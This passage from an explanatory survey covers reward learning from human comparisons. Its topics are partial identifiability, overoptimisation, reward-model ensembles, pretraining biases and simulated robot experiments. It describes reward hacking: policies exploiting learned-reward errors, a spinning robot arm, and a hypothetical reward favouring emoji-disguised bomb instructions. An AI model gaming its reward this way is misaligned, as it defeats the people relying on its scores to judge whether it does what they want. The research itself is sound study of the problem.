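The count also doesn't depend on how much the data vary in each direction. In the earlier example with an effective dimension of about 22, Cover's formula would still use all 2,048 features. A reward can make up for tiny differences in a feature by giving that feature a weight hundreds of times larger, and such a reward counts the same as any other in the formula. A penalty on the size of the weights would make training very unlikely to produce such a reward.

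### Ambiguity that remains with unlimited data

Cover's ambiguity shrinks as people answer more comparisons, provided that the comparisons test the relevant directions, but some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this partial identifiability and work out which reward functions still fit the data. They allow any reward function over the steps that a system can take, not only weighted sums.

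The answer depends on what people compare. If they compare clips of any length and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited data fix the reward of every step that is possible in that environment. If they compare only complete runs from the start, some rewards remain indistinguishable. Imagine a reward that gives the robot 5 extra points whenever it enters the kitchen and takes 5 away whenever it leaves. If every run starts and ends outside the kitchen, the extra points always cancel, so no comparison of complete runs can reveal them. They also have no effect on which run is best. (The general version of this change, called potential shaping, includes a correction for rewards that count for less the later they come.)

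People who never make mistakes provide less information about their preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, we can infer that the gap in reward is about 1. If they choose A every time, we learn only that A is better. That may not be enough when actions have uncertain results. For example, a robot can't decide whether to accept B or take an even chance of A or C if it knows only that A is better than B and B is better than C. But Skalse and colleagues caution that the extra information from mistakes depends heavily on people making them exactly as the model assumes.

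Rewards inferred from behaviour are also ambiguous, a problem Skalse and Abate (2024) study in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, and then we cannot tell them apart however much of that behaviour we observe. The inference also relies on a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and every practical model is partly wrong.

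### Differences that don't matter

Whether leftover ambiguity is a problem depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues say that an application tolerates an ambiguity if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result. The ambiguity about the kitchen bonus meets this condition when the aim is to find the best policy.

The same thing happens with chatbots when people compare two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every answer to one prompt and 3 points to every answer to another doesn't change the gaps between answers to the same prompt, so the reward function fits the comparisons equally well. Best-of-n selection picks the same answer as before. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also has the same best policy, because the added points scale the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, which leaves the answers' probabilities unchanged.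 The added points would matter only if someone compared scores across prompts, for example by discarding every answer that scored below 5.

A feature that describes only the prompt, such as its topic, shouldn't count towards d in Cover's formula, because it is the same for both answers and cancels out of the difference in reward. It counts only if the reward combines it with a feature of the answer, as when people want short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for advice.

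Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not affect best-of-n selection. But with a KL penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β, so the policy may move much further from its starting point.

### When people disagree with each other

Rival objectives are functions that all fit the same answers, but when annotators disagree, there may be no function that fits every answer. Suppose one annotator always prefers the shorter of two otherwise equal answers and another always prefers the longer. A reward model trained on both may learn that length makes no difference, even though it matters to both annotators. More comparisons from the same two people would only reinforce this result.

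Showing the same pair to several people can distinguish the two situations. If they all agree on a comparison that was ambiguous, their answer rules out some of the rival objectives. If they keep disagreeing, the problem is how to combine their preferences into a single score, which may be impossible, and counting the functions that fit can't help. Occasional mistakes can look like disagreement, so it helps to ask each person more than once.

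### Why a count isn't a probability of error

Cover's formula treats every pattern that a weighted sum can fit as equally likely, even absurd ones, so his 33% does not mean that a reward model with 250 features gets a large share of new comparisons wrong. Suppose someone would rather break one plate than leave two, but would rather leave fifteen than break one. A weighted sum can fit these answers, for example by awarding one point for each plate left and five for each plate broken. No family wants this, but the formula treats this pattern as just as likely as the sensible one.

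The pattern-recognition site 37steps makes this objection. Its author taught students for 25 years that Cover's result is a reason to avoid having many features, but stopped because neural networks and other methods worked well in cases where, by that rule, they shouldn't have. The author accepts the mathematics but argues that real labels are far from random, because similar things usually belong to the same class and people choose features that make sense for the problem. Cover noted in 1964 that the analysis did not consider clustering by category or the tendency of training methods to place the boundary midway between the classes.

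Even in a simple case, ambiguous comparisons are about three times as common as wrong predictions. In the earlier example with ten comparisons and two features, about 18% of new comparisons are ambiguous if the true weights and the comparisons all point in random directions. This is more than Cover's 10% because the true weights are more likely to lie in a wide wedge than in a narrow one. A reward picked at random from the correct wedge gets only about 6% of new comparisons wrong.

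Trained reward models are also more accurate than the count suggests. For the 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons in Pukdee and colleagues' experiment, Cover's formula predicts that about 69% of new comparisons are ambiguous. A head that guessed on all of these and got every other comparison right would score about 65%, but the worst trained head scored 74%. This shows that the formula is a poor guide to accuracy, although it isn't a strict test of the formula because the labels in these datasets are noisy and the features are correlated.

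Ng's comparison of the l1 and l2 penalties shows that the extra accuracy can come from the choice of penalty. With 100 examples and 1,000 features in general position, a weighted sum can fit any labels, and the sums that fit them can disagree about every new example. The l1 penalty still succeeded where the l2 penalty failed, because it favours rewards that use few features.

The objection shows that "the learned function is probably wrong" doesn't follow from "many functions fit", but it doesn't refute the second premise. In Ng's experiment, the examples alone did not determine the answers for new cases. The l1 penalty did so by adding an assumption that happened to be true. When a reward model gets an ambiguous comparison right, it is because the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some functions over others, suits the true reward. A perfect fit to the training comparisons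 can't confirm that the bias is suitable, because the rival functions fit them perfectly too.

Held-out comparisons can provide some evidence, but only about outcomes like those in the test set. The argument that similar things have similar labels also weakens as a policy moves away from its training data. When a system ends up in situations very different from those it was trained on, Skalse and colleagues conclude that the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

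## Where fitting reward functions disagree, and what chooses among them

Having several objectives that fit the data does no harm as long as they agree on every outcome the system produces. The argument's third premise is that they disagree on outcomes outside the data, and that optimisation leads to those outcomes. Simple arithmetic shows why optimisation would lead there.

### Why optimisation finds overrated outcomes

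The score a reward model gives an answer is the answer's true reward plus an error. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 equally good answers, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 selection then picks the answer with the largest error, so the user sees an answer that is overrated by 1.77 points on average, even though the reward model's errors average zero. If the true rewards vary as much as the errors do, the selected answer scores about 2.5 points above average, of which 1.25 points are true reward and 1.25 are error.

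Errors also tend to be larger where data are thin. Suppose 15 of the 16 equally good answers resemble the training data, so their errors have a standard deviation of only 0.2. The last answer is unusual, and its error has a standard deviation of 3. It gets the highest score about 45% of the time, and when it does, the reward model overrates it by about 2.6 points on average. Picking the highest score selects for these errors even if the search isn't designed to exploit them, because unusual answers get extreme scores in both directions and only the high ones are picked.

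*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) simulated a choice among three options where the worst option also had the least certain reward estimate. A policy optimised on the estimates had a 39% chance of doing worse than a random choice. When the policy was more cautious about uncertain options, the chance fell to 0.15%.

Searching over more answers makes overrating worse, though slowly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that if the errors rarely take extreme values, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v measures the spread of the errors. This limit leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, since it can't affect the choice. Going from 16 answers to 256 raises the limit by 41%. But the result assumes that large errors stay equally rare throughout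 the search. Reinforcement learning can break this assumption, because each round moves the policy towards answers that scored well in the last, and the new answers may be further from the data.

A KL penalty slows this movement but can still leave the policy worse than it was at the start. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer really is and s is a spurious feature. With α = 0.6, an answer A with q = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0.54, while an answer B with q = 0.5 and s = 1 scores 0.70. If the policy starts by giving each answer half the time, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength 0.1 gives B 83% of the time, and the average q falls from 0.70 to 0.57.

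### When a small error guarantees a good policy

All these examples assume errors of a certain size, so a sufficiently accurate reward model might avoid the problem. In a summary of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) work out when it does. They measure the reward model's error as the average gap between the learned and true rewards on the training distribution, divided by the true reward's range. They measure the policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a training distribution safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every reward model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

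Their first theorem is encouraging. If the training distribution gives every possible action in every situation some probability, it is safe once ε is small enough, because the learned reward then has to be nearly right everywhere. But how small ε must be depends on the rarest case. For a single prompt, their condition comes to roughly

ε < p × L / √2

where p is the probability of the rarest answer. If that answer appears once in a million and L is 0.1, the error must be below 0.00000007 of the reward's range. Fluri and colleagues prove that this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. This is the curse of dimensionality again, because each added feature spreads the same data over more combinations and makes the rarest one rarer.

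Their second result covers an error that is fixed in advance. If some bad policy only produces outcomes that together make up less than ε of the training data, the distribution is unsafe. A reward model can overrate those outcomes and be right about everything else, and its average error will still be small. In their example, someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, and one possible answer gives the instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space. With made-up numbers, it looks like this:

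| Answer | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Instructions in plain English | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with cat emojis | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is 0.2% of the reward's range, but the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the instructions with cat emojis, so its regret is 1.

Whether a KL penalty prevents this depends on its strength. If the policy starts with the probabilities in the table, a penalty of strength 0.5 keeps the emoji answer at about 1%, but a strength of 0.1 lets it rise to 97%. A stronger penalty isn't a general solution, because training on comparisons puts almost no limit on the emoji answer's score. Only about 0.2% of pairs include that answer, and a predicted probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so a score of 200 would add little to the average prediction error. Fluri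 and colleagues prove that RLHF is unsafe at any strength of KL penalty if every prompt has a bad answer that the initial policy is unlikely enough to give.

Better data may not solve the problem either. If the reward model's error is ε and there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose outcomes don't overlap, no training distribution is safe, because the outcomes of at least one of those policies must make up ε or less of the distribution. With an error of 1%, a hundred different styles of harmful answer are enough for this to happen.

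These results describe the worst reward model that fits the data, but they don't establish how likely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues point out that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leave open how many real failures have this cause. A real reward model doesn't store a separate score for each style of answer. If its features represent the instructions themselves, it may penalise those instructions in any style. The same objection applies to counting the functions that fit, and answering it requires examining the reward models that training produces.

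### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran an early controlled test with language models. They pretrained T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text the model learns from. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human judgements, again with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation helpfully.

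The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy was 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points across all tasks and sizes.

The models agreed much less about which answer was best. This table shows how often two of the largest models picked the same summary out of n:

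| n | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

With 16 candidates, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time at every size, on both summaries and conversations.

Some of this disagreement must be harmless, because two of the 16 summaries may be about equally good. A better test is to score one reward model's top choice with other reward models. When one of the largest models was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, its average score for the chosen summary was 2.21 points higher than for a single random one. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. So about a quarter of the apparent improvement was specific to the selecting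 model and its pretraining. The share was similar for the smaller models, so greater size did not reduce it. The real improvement could be smaller still, since all the models may overrate the same summaries.

As Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to write summaries, the reward models' rankings of its outputs also diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds. This is direct evidence for the third premise, because the models had learned from the same judgements and were about equally accurate.

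Accuracy on a fixed dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that accuracy alone did not predict how much a reward model improved the policy in its experiments. Reward models that were accurate on existing answers but inaccurate on the policy's own answers tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy gets high scores without doing what people want.

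Banerjee and colleagues found large differences even between reward models with the same pretraining. They scored the same answers with ten reward models, and the variance of the ten scores for each answer ranged from 3 to 14. The gap between the scores of good and bad answers also varied between models, so the models differed by more than a constant.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The ten models were scoring heads, with 2,048 weights each, on a single frozen copy of the language model Gemma 2B. Each head trained on half of about 50,000 comparisons with a very low learning rate, so much of the variation may come from the heads' random starting weights. The variance of a gap also doesn't show whether the heads disagree about which answer is better. If one head's scores were double another's, their gaps would differ even though they ranked the answers identically.

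### Averaging several reward models

Combining reward models that overrate different answers should cancel some of their errors. Such a group is called an ensemble, and there are several rules for combining its scores. Suppose five models all give answer A a score of 2, while four of them give answer B a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 9.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.6 | B |
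| Median | 2 | 1 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2 | −0.6 | A |

The mean lets one badly wrong model determine the result, while the other rules require agreement among more models. Those other rules only make sense if the models' scores have a common zero, which comparisons don't provide. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls each pair's scores towards zero.

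In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles of five reward models could prevent overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward starts to fall. A larger reward model served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons, and the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human mistakes. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, taking the ensemble's minimum score or subtracting a multiple of the variance prevented overoptimisation. Taking the mean score did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

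Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements and found smaller benefits. They used a larger reward model to compare the best of 64 summaries with an ordinary summary from the same policy. The best summary won 85.3% of the time when chosen by a single model, 87.3% when chosen by an ensemble with one pretraining seed, and 90% when chosen by an ensemble with five. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

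One possible reason for the difference is that Coste and colleagues' true reward was also a reward model built on a language model. If it shared some of the ensemble's faults, responses that exploited those faults would have been scored as better.

### Why shared errors survive

The ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments still failed in obvious ways. In the conversation task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the summary task, the summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. In a third task, where the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The members of the ensembles rewarded the same patterns,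 so combining them did not help.

The size of the benefit depends on how strongly the errors correlate. If each of J models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the variance of the ensemble's average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

This equals the variance for J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) models with independent errors. If ρ is 0.5, five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand to less than two.

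Subtracting the standard deviation of the models' scores doesn't correct an error that all the models share, because that error doesn't make their scores differ. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such an error from the scores alone. Suppose every model overrates lists by two points. Accurate models would give the same scores if people liked lists two points more. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements or a program that can check the answers.

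Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to a maths problem. None chose correct answers significantly more often than the plain mean did. But the small language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Recent language models share many errors even when different companies build them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard test, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller open models were equivalent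 to about 3.5. These judges were prompted general language models, so the correlations may be different for trained reward models.

Adding weaker judges can help a little. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to a group of six frontier judges, the group's equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and its majority-vote accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. But the most independent group was not the most accurate, as the three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

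An ensemble can therefore detect an ambiguous comparison only if its members disagree about it. If training leads every member to the same part of the cone of fitting weights, the ensemble will show little uncertainty about comparisons that the data don't settle, even if the cone is wide.

### Pretraining as the tie-breaker

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, changing the pretraining seed affected the choice of answer more than changing the fine-tuning seed did. This suggests that what a reward model learns in pretraining determines its preference in many ambiguous comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines which answers pretraining favors.

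The researchers studied ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model ranked possible answers from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. Some of the words express agency (individual goals and achievement), such as "success" and "freedom", while others express communion (relationships with other people), such as "love" and "family".

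The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized but affected the top answers. When Christian and colleagues considered every word or word fragment that both families can produce, the Gemma-based models' top ten contained on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' contained 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

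The same difference appeared in the original Llama and Gemma language models, before anyone had trained them on preferences. Llama gave a higher probability to agency words, and Gemma to communion words. This suggests that the base model contributed to the difference among the ten models, though they came from several developers who used different data, which could also have contributed.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. They also trained separate models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The gap shrank as the data grew and closed at roughly 100,000 comparisons.

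That figure doesn't hold for every base model. In another experiment, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen preferred communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on Skywork, and remained after 106,000 comparisons from the other dataset.

A large gap also remained between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But the team's training objective included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and this term may have preserved the base model's biases too. The result therefore doesn't show that a gap would remain after training on that many comparisons without the term.

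One-word answers to questions about the greatest thing in the world are probably rare in preference data, so these results show what a reward model does where it has little evidence, but not how much the bias affects ordinary answers. The controlled experiments also used small models and low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that restricts how much the network can change, so their results might not hold for larger models or other fine-tuning methods. Larger models may not be less biased, though, since the difference between Llama and Gemma over "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with size among the original language models.

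Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer. The experiments show that the base model affects the choice, but not that the choice is bad. Relying on pretraining is also reasonable, because it gives reward models useful features that let them learn from a few thousand comparisons. A network with random weights would have to learn those features from the comparisons themselves. Pretraining also gives different models a lot in common. Eisenstein and colleagues' models picked the same summary far more often than chance, even when their pretraining seeds differed.

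The objection to these tie-breaking preferences is that nobody chose them, and accuracy on held-out data doesn't reveal them. Collecting more comparisons can weaken them, as it did for Llama and Gemma, but the amount needed varies with the base model and perhaps with the value in question. Comparing reward models built on different base models can expose some of the ambiguous comparisons, which people can then label. But it can't expose a preference that all the base models share. For example, if every reward model overrates lists, a developer who checks only where the models disagree will miss the error.

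## Irrelevant and spurious features in robot experiments

In a simulated robot task, researchers know the true reward, so they can check what a reward model has learned and how well a policy trained on it performs by that measure. When two chatbot reward models disagree, there is no known true reward to check them against. Simulation is therefore well suited to testing the fourth premise, that accidental correlations bias the choice among reward functions that fit the data towards a wrong one.

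### High accuracy, failed tasks

Tien and colleagues used three main tasks. Reacher uses the two-jointed arm, Feeding uses the robot that brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching a robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers classified 8 of the 13 input features as irrelevant in Reacher, 21 of 40 in Feeding, and 23 of 42 in Itch Scratching.

The labels came from the true reward instead of from people. The researchers trained an expert policy on that reward and produced worse runs by replacing some of its actions with random ones. Comparing every pair among 40, 120 and 324 runs gave datasets of 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. The largest dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because all its comparisons come from 324 mixtures of expert and random behaviour.

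The reward model was a small network with two hidden layers. The researchers tested it on 1,770 comparisons among 60 new runs, then used it to train a policy for a million steps. The table gives success rates averaged over three random seeds, and the test accuracy for the largest dataset.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 | Success, 52,326 | Success, true reward |
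|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The last column shows that reinforcement learning can solve all three tasks, but it might still have failed to maximise the learned rewards. To check this, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with each learned reward. With the largest dataset, the policy that failed scored higher in every task (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher, 277 against 124 in Feeding and 16.6 against 10.3 in Itch Scratching), so the optimisation had worked and the learned reward was wrong. They call it reward misidentification when a learned reward has a low test error but leads to poor true performance when a policy optimises it.

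More data helped a lot in Feeding and very little in the other two tasks. In Reacher the average true reward was much worse with 52,326 comparisons (−42.7) than with 780 (−13.3), even though the success rate was slightly higher.

HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, is a counterexample. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the input features. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the policy trained on it above the expert, as in the other tasks. With 7,140 it scored the two about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the expert far higher. The policy still did badly, but Tien and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement learning. So irrelevant inputs may do no lasting harm when the true reward is very simple and there are many comparisons.

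### Why the arm learned to spin

The policy trained for Reacher folded its arm and spun very fast. This is odd, because in the test data the reward model correctly scored a run with a folded arm below a run that reached the target.

To find the cause, Tien and colleagues calculated how much the learned reward changed when each input changed slightly. The learned reward rose slightly with joint speed, which does not affect the true reward. In the training data, high-reward states were slightly more likely to have high joint speeds, and the reward model had learned this correlation.

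A small weight can cause large errors outside the training data. With made-up numbers, suppose that reaching the target is worth 2 points and each unit of speed is worth 0.02. If speeds in the training runs go up to 5, speed adds at most 0.1 points, which is too little to change most rankings. But an arm spinning at a speed of 200 gets 4 points, twice as many as for reaching the target. The test runs can't show this error because their speeds are in the same range as in the training runs.

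Besides the problem with joint speed, the learned reward increased as the fingertip moved away from the target in one direction, and it rewarded torque at one joint, although the true reward penalises torque at both. These features are relevant, so the spinning arm alone doesn't show how much of the harm came from irrelevant ones.

The researchers varied the number of irrelevant features in the reward model's input, using the 7,140 comparisons. Performance fell almost linearly as the number of these features rose, and removing all of them improved it greatly. Removing them also raised test accuracy slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence that these features were spurious.

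This is strong evidence that the extra features caused harm. They may have led the reward model to learn the wrong reward because they correlated with the labels, as the fourth premise claims, or the model may have had more to learn from the same data, as the first premise claims.

### Adding pure noise

Features made of random numbers come closer to isolating the second explanation, because they have no systematic relationship with the labels. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) added such features to standard simulated tasks. In one task, a two-legged robot has to run, and the 17 original features describe its body. The table shows the true return of a widely used algorithm, PEBBLE, trained with 1,000 simulated comparisons.

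| Share of features that are noise | Features in total (approximate) | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 765 |
| 20% | 21 | 737 |
| 50% | 34 | 678 |
| 70% | 57 | 474 |
| 90% | 170 | 238 |
| 95% | 340 | 109 |

Doubling the number of features reduced the return by about 11%, and multiplying it by ten reduced it by about 69%. With 90% noise, going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 raised the return only from 176 to 277. This did not make up the loss, so a shortage of comparisons is probably not the whole explanation.

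Part of the reason is that the policy's own networks also received the noise. Muslimani and colleagues developed a method that repeatedly cuts a network's weakest input connections and grows new ones elsewhere. With 90% noise and 1,000 comparisons, the return was 238 without the method, 265 with it on the reward model alone, 327 with it on the policy's networks alone, and 385 with it on both. The noise therefore seems to have hurt the policy's learning at least as much as the reward model's, and the table overstates the damage to the reward model.

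PEBBLE performed worse when the noise resembled real measurements. With 4,000 comparisons, its return was 94 when the researchers drew the random values from the distributions of the robot's actual features, compared with 263 for ordinary noise, though the results varied widely between runs.

### When a relevant feature does the damage

Removing the irrelevant features did not help in Feeding, because the signed gap that led the spoon behind the person's head is a relevant feature, not a spurious one. If the designer had also listed the absolute distance to the mouth, the distance part of the true reward would depend only on that new feature. The signed gap would then be spurious, even with the same robot and data. Whether a feature is relevant therefore depends on which other features are on the list.

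Reacher has a similar ambiguity. The joint angles determine the fingertip's position, and together with the target's coordinates they determine the offset that the true reward uses. A reward model could therefore calculate the same reward without the offset, from features that Tien and colleagues classify as irrelevant. In Feeding, they also classify the spoon's position as irrelevant, but one term of the true reward uses it. Even with the reward formula, it isn't always clear which features are irrelevant.

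Relevant features also caused the failure in Itch Scratching. As in Feeding, the learned reward relied on a signed distance. It also gave too much weight to the movements of two joints. The robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while trying to keep the tool near the itch.

### Hiding one feature and adding another

Limiting a reward model's inputs to avoid spurious features can also remove information the task requires. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model in Feeding, the success rate dropped from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the person's mouth, but it spilled the food.

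A policy trained on the true reward succeeded at feeding someone 99.0% of the time without the hidden information, so the task itself didn't require it. The reward model did need it, because the labels depended on what happened to the food. Without it, the model gave more weight to a joint angle and to two components of the robot's actions, which had no bearing on the outcome. Hiding a relevant feature can thus make a reward model rely more on spurious ones.

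The 97.3% is much higher than the 60.3% in the main experiment, probably because this experiment used a larger reward model. Larger networks steadily improved the policy only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance rose as the network grew, then fell below that of the smallest network.

Adding a feature can also help. In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough from its last point of contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, yet the policy still couldn't scratch after the researchers increased the data, enlarged the network, removed the irrelevant features and used error-free labels. Performance rose sharply when they added one feature, "scratched", indicating whether a scratch had just happened.

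The "scratched" feature contained no new information, since a program can calculate it from the other inputs, but it made the true reward much simpler to express. A single weight on this feature can capture most of what matters. Without it, the network has to learn a combination of several conditions, and Tien and colleagues suspect that it instead learned simpler correlations that held throughout each run. The first premise therefore needs to be qualified, because an extra feature can reduce the number of comparisons needed if it makes the true reward simpler.

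### Mistakes in the labels

Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge. One chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to the early part of each run, one skipped pairs in which both runs were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies trained on the resulting reward models did much worse than with perfect labels, but the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. For the Bradley–Terry judge and the judge who skipped pairs, it was at least as high as with perfect labels.

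The Bradley–Terry judge gave the wrong answer for fewer than 3% of pairs. Collecting more comparisons from this judge seemed to make the policy worse, although the share of wrong answers stayed about the same. The judge that skipped pairs made no mistakes, so the harm in its case probably came from missing data. The reward model learns which bad outcomes are worse from comparisons between two bad runs.

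The researchers used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that can't affect the best policy, to measure where the reward models' errors were. In Feeding, they compared a model trained on noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry judge with one trained on perfect labels. The model with noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130). These differences are small and come from only three seeds, but a larger network showed the same pattern compared with a smaller one. It was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) and further away during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

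Tien and colleagues tried penalising policies for behaviour unlike the reward model's training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish that data from the policy's behaviour, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of the estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths helped, and performance got even worse. The classifier stayed fixed while the policy trained, so training could favour behaviour that both the classifier and the reward model scored wrongly. The usual KL penalty for chatbots doesn't have this weakness, because it uses the policy's actual probabilities instead of a classifier's estimate, so the failure is weak evidence against that penalty. In a preliminary test, collecting new comparisons as the policy changed did not solve the problem either.

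### When two explanations fit every comparison

The Reacher comparisons contained some evidence against the spurious features, but other experiments remove nearly all such evidence. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed a small grid world in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent always walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, even though the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. The methods they tested differed mainly in how many of the five random seeds led to a reward for the spurious goal.

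In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour in the training data, so a reward for size and a reward for colour fitted every comparison equally well. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still gave a higher ranking to runs in which the robot handled the larger cube. Some models received numerical measurements of the scene and others received images.

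| Task | Measurements, original colours | Measurements, swapped colours | Images, original colours | Images, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

An accuracy of 5.3% means the model was choosing almost entirely by colour. Given measurements, the model for the pushing task chose almost entirely by size. The labels fit choosing by size and choosing by colour equally well, so the difference must come from the learner's inductive bias, which depends on the network and on how the input represents size and colour.

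When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, the standard methods improved only marginally. Adding a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", worked much better. Their method ties the predicted preference to the part of the reward model's internal representation that matches the stated reason. Trained on picking and placing together, with 1,000 comparisons for each, it reached 82% on Pick with swapped colours, and 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. A standard model trained on the same two tasks reached 60%. But the reasons were computer-generated and always correct, and people's explanations may be wrong.

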